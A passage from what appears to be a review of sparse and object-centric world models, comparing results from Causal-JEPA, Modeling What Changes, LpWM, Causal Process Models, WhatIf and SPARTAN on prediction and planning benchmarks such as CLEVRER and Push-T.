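Nam and colleagues don't assume that the global graph is sparse, and cite Pandaram and colleagues' finding as a reason. They define an object's influence neighbourhood as the smallest set of other variables that contains all the information the rest of the scene provides about the object while it is hidden. They prove that a model which ignores part of this set can't make the best possible predictions. This result follows almost directly from the definition, and the set needn't consist of causes. Two toy cars driven by one remote control would be in each other's neighbourhoods without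 interacting, and Nam and colleagues accept that a shared hidden cause can have this effect.

They tested the model on CLEVRER, a collection of simulated videos of colliding objects with questions about them. Some questions are counterfactual, such as what would have happened without a particular object. One of two vision networks, VideoSAUR or SAVi, produced seven slots. The world model extended each video from 128 to 160 frames, and a separate network used the predicted slots to answer the questions. Each cell gives the percentage of all questions answered correctly, then the percentage of counterfactual questions answered correctly.

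| Slots hidden in training | VideoSAUR slots | SAVi slots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.8, 47.7 | 77.3, 41.1 |
| 1 | 84.0, 49.7 | 78.4, 43.1 |
| 2 | 84.6, 50.3 | 83.9, 60.2 |
| 3 | 87.6, 63.6 | 79.0, 43.8 |
| 4 | 89.4, 68.8 | 73.3, 34.1 |

The first row shows results for the same model without hidden slots, so the comparison isolates the effect of hiding them. The 21-point gain on counterfactual questions overstates the improvement because a question counts as correct only if the model judges every answer option correctly. Accuracy on individual options rose from 79.5% to 88.7%. The best number of slots to hide depends on the vision network. Hiding four was best with VideoSAUR, but with SAVi it was worse than hiding none.

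With SAVi's slots, OCVP-Seq came closest to Causal-JEPA. It processes each object's own motion and its interactions separately. It correctly answered 83.1% of all questions and 56.1% of the counterfactual ones, less than 1 point behind Causal-JEPA overall and 4 points behind on counterfactuals. OCVP-Seq was also trained to reconstruct the images, which Causal-JEPA doesn't need. Without that training, OCVP-Seq's scores fell to 80.1% and 43.0%.

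The other test was Push-T, in which a simulated robot has to push a T-shaped block into a target position. A planner tries many sequences of actions in the world model and chooses the one that ends closest to the goal.

| World model | Description of each frame | Success |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 196 image patches | 91.3% |
| The same predictor with slots | 6 tokens | 60.7% |
| JEPA predictor, nothing hidden | 6 tokens | 76.0% |
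| Causal-JEPA, one slot hidden | 6 tokens | 88.7% |

Dividing the scene into slots made planning much worse at first. Changing the predictor recovered half of the loss, and hiding a slot recovered most of the rest. The final model's advantage over DINO-WM is speed. Its input is about 1% of the size, and planning for 50 trials took 673 seconds instead of 5,763. Push-T has only one block to push, so it mainly tests contact between the robot and that block.

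Nam and colleagues also tried hiding scattered pieces of the slots' histories. On some tasks this worked as well as hiding whole objects, but hiding whole objects made training steadier and gave better answers to questions involving many interactions. The objects in all these tests came from the pretrained networks, and the researchers note that the quality of those networks limits the model's performance.

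### Better than assuming that nothing moves?

When most things in a scene stand still, a model can score well by predicting that everything stays where it is. Thakkar, Shah and Gote (2026), in *Modeling What Changes*, report this comparison. Their model predicts the position and angle of 5-centimetre boxes that a robot pushes around a simulated table. For box i, the prediction is

p̂ᵢ(t+1) = pᵢ(t) + gᵢΔᵢ

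where pᵢ is the box's present position and angle, Δᵢ is the predicted change, and the gate gᵢ is 1 if the model expects the box to move and 0 if not. The simulator supplied the positions and velocities, and during training it also told the gate which boxes had really moved. The rival was a dense network, with roughly ten times as many parameters, that predicted the new position and angle of every box from scratch.

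The table gives the average error, which combines metres and radians in a single number, so only comparisons within a row mean much. The dense and gated errors for all boxes are averages over three training runs, and the other columns come from one run.

| Boxes | Dense, all boxes | Gated, all boxes | No change, all boxes | Gated, moved boxes | No change, moved boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.347 | 0.136 | 0.128 | 0.312 | 0.348 |
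| 5 | 0.319 | 0.101 | 0.107 | 0.426 | 0.446 |
| 8 | 0.329 | 0.071 | 0.081 | 0.466 | 0.470 |

The gated model was 2.5 to 4.6 times more accurate than the dense one, but a baseline that assumes nothing moves did about as well as the gated model. For the boxes that did move, the gated model's error was 10%, 4% and 1% lower than the baseline's.

The gate worked well, since 92% to 97% of the boxes it selected had moved. Telling the model which boxes moved did not reduce its error on them, so the hard part is predicting how far a box slides and turns. The dense network did worse mainly because it predicted movement for boxes that stayed still. With three boxes, its average error on stationary ones was 0.211, compared with 0.001 for the gated model. Part of this gap may be unrelated to sparsity, because the dense network predicted positions rather than changes in position. Thakkar and colleagues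 acknowledge that they didn't test a dense network that predicts changes.

When the model predicted 20 steps ahead from its own predictions, it did worse than the no-change assumption. Its errors were 0.373, 0.293 and 0.182 for three, five and eight boxes, compared with 0.277, 0.180 and 0.108 for the no-change assumption.

Planning to push one of three boxes to within 5 centimetres of a goal was even harder. A planner with access to the true simulator always succeeded, and a hand-written controller succeeded 95% of the time, but the planner never succeeded with either learned model. The dense model predicted that boxes would move 5 to 10 centimetres without being touched, while the gate failed to open in the unfamiliar situations that the planner explored. Thakkar and colleagues then changed the gated model's inputs and trained both models on more varied data. The gated model's success rate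 rose to 23%, while the dense model's stayed at zero. Random actions succeeded 15% of the time, as did the worst of the gated model's three training runs, and the researchers conclude that their model is not significantly better than random.

The gate depends on sparse change, not sparse interaction. On a table with friction the two nearly coincide, because a box at rest moves only when something pushes it. On ice, every box could drift without interacting with any other, and the gate would still have to open for all of them. The model also receives only a summary of the other boxes, so it has no graph of which box pushes which. The study therefore provides little evidence against sparse interaction, but it shows that a dense model can be very easy to beat.

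### Sparse codes and contact

A model can also be sparse without containing any objects. In *LpWM*, Kuang, Dagade and colleagues (2026) train a network to describe each whole image by one long list of numbers, many of them exactly zero. They wanted to know whether such descriptions are easier to predict.

In the most extreme version, we divide all possible states of the scene into N small cells and represent the current state as a list of N numbers, with a 1 for the cell the scene is in and 0 for the others. An action moves the 1 to another cell. Multiplying the list by a matrix that depends on the action does this exactly, however complicated the motion is. The only error comes from the size of the cells, and for a scene with d coordinates it shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d). Halving the error therefore takes 2ᵈ times as many cells, which is twice as many for a block on a track but 4,096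 times as many for four blocks with two position coordinates and an angle each. If each block had its own list, each list would only have to be eight times as long. This is a reason to divide a scene into objects, provided they seldom interact.

In practice, Kuang and colleagues used a compromise in which between 28% and 63% of the numbers were nonzero. On Push-T, with predictors of intermediate complexity, the planning success rate was 11 to 57 percentage points higher with these sparser descriptions than with dense ones. Both kinds of description failed with the simplest predictor, and the advantage over the main dense method disappeared with the most powerful predictors.

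They also found that, in a simple world made of zones with different forces, the set of nonzero numbers changed when the rules of the scene changed. The set identified the zone even when nothing in the image marked the boundaries, and the sizes of the numbers showed the position within the zone.

A simulated arm handling a cube gave a different result. The researchers measured the overlap between the sets for consecutive frames as the number of shared members divided by the number that appear in either frame. If the first three numbers are nonzero in one frame and the second to fourth are nonzero in the next, two out of four are shared, and the overlap is 0.5. Changes in the set correlated strongly with the arm's motion (about 0.87) but hardly at all with contact between the gripper and the cube (about 0.05).

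The researchers then added a training term that penalises changes in the code between neighbouring frames. The correlation with arm motion fell to 0.40, while the correlation with contact rose to 0.61 and that with the cube's motion to 0.80. An arm moves most of the time, whereas contact starts and stops only occasionally, so penalising frequent changes favours a code that changes with contact. Singling out contact here therefore required an assumption about time in addition to sparsity. The better match with contact did not improve planning. The code also doesn't show where the cube ends and the table begins, since it describes the whole image.

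### Links chosen by agents and actions

In *Causal Process Models* (Orujlu, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2026), software agents that learn by trial and error choose which pairs of objects exchange a force at each step. A force can affect only the two objects that produced it. The model also sorts the numbers describing each object by whether they affect other objects, whether they can change, and whether the agents need them to choose the pairs. For example, a ball's mass affects a collision but doesn't change in it, its velocity affects the collision and changes in it, and its colour may change with the lighting without affecting the collision.

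Orujlu and colleagues report that their network predicts significantly better than models in which every object is connected to every other, particularly over longer periods and when the number of objects varies. The network learns a fixed number of object masks from the images rather than receiving them from a simulator, which makes it more relevant to finding objects than SPARTAN. However, good predictions don't by themselves prove that each mask covers one object.

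*WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) makes the graph depend on the action being considered. Pushing the red block may add an arrow from the red block to the blue one, and lifting the red block may remove it. This suggests how sparse coupling could help a planner compare actions. If neither of two actions affects the napkin, its future is the same under both, so the planner can use one prediction of that future for both actions. Any error in that prediction then cancels out of the comparison.

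*WhatIf* also proves that recordings of single actions don't settle how two actions would compare on the same occasion. Suppose a random disturbance U follows a bell curve centred on zero. In one world, a block moves by U whichever action the robot takes. In another, it moves by U after the first action and by −U after the second. Recordings from the two worlds are statistically identical, because U and −U have the same distribution. But switching actions on a given occasion would never change the block's movement in the first world and would nearly always change it in the second. A sparse graph learned from ordinary video doesn't remove this ambiguity. The paper describes experiments to test its method but gives no results, so it isn't yet evidence that assuming sparse interaction helps.

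### Could sparse coupling find the objects?

*SPARTAN* leaves open whether separate objects would emerge if the network that describes the images were trained together with the sparse world model. A simple case suggests that a penalty on arrows would not be enough to produce them.

Suppose we gave SPARTAN the two halves of a rigid ball as separate tokens, each with its own position, orientation and motion. The halves constantly exert forces on each other, but the model could predict where each half will go next from that half's own state, for the same reason that we can work out the motion of a whole steel block from one chip. The penalty would therefore remove any arrow between the halves. Splitting two balls into halves would increase the penalty only when the balls collide, because four tokens instead of two would then need information about the other ball. Putting the whole scene into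 one token would remove those arrows too. The penalty therefore always favours larger tokens, and token size must be limited to prevent everything from being merged.

If we hide tokens, as Causal-JEPA does, the visible half of a ball shows where the hidden half is at every moment, but the other balls reveal something about a hidden ball only when it hits them. A learner could use this difference to group the two halves as one object and keep the balls separate, though it would also group the two toy cars as one object.
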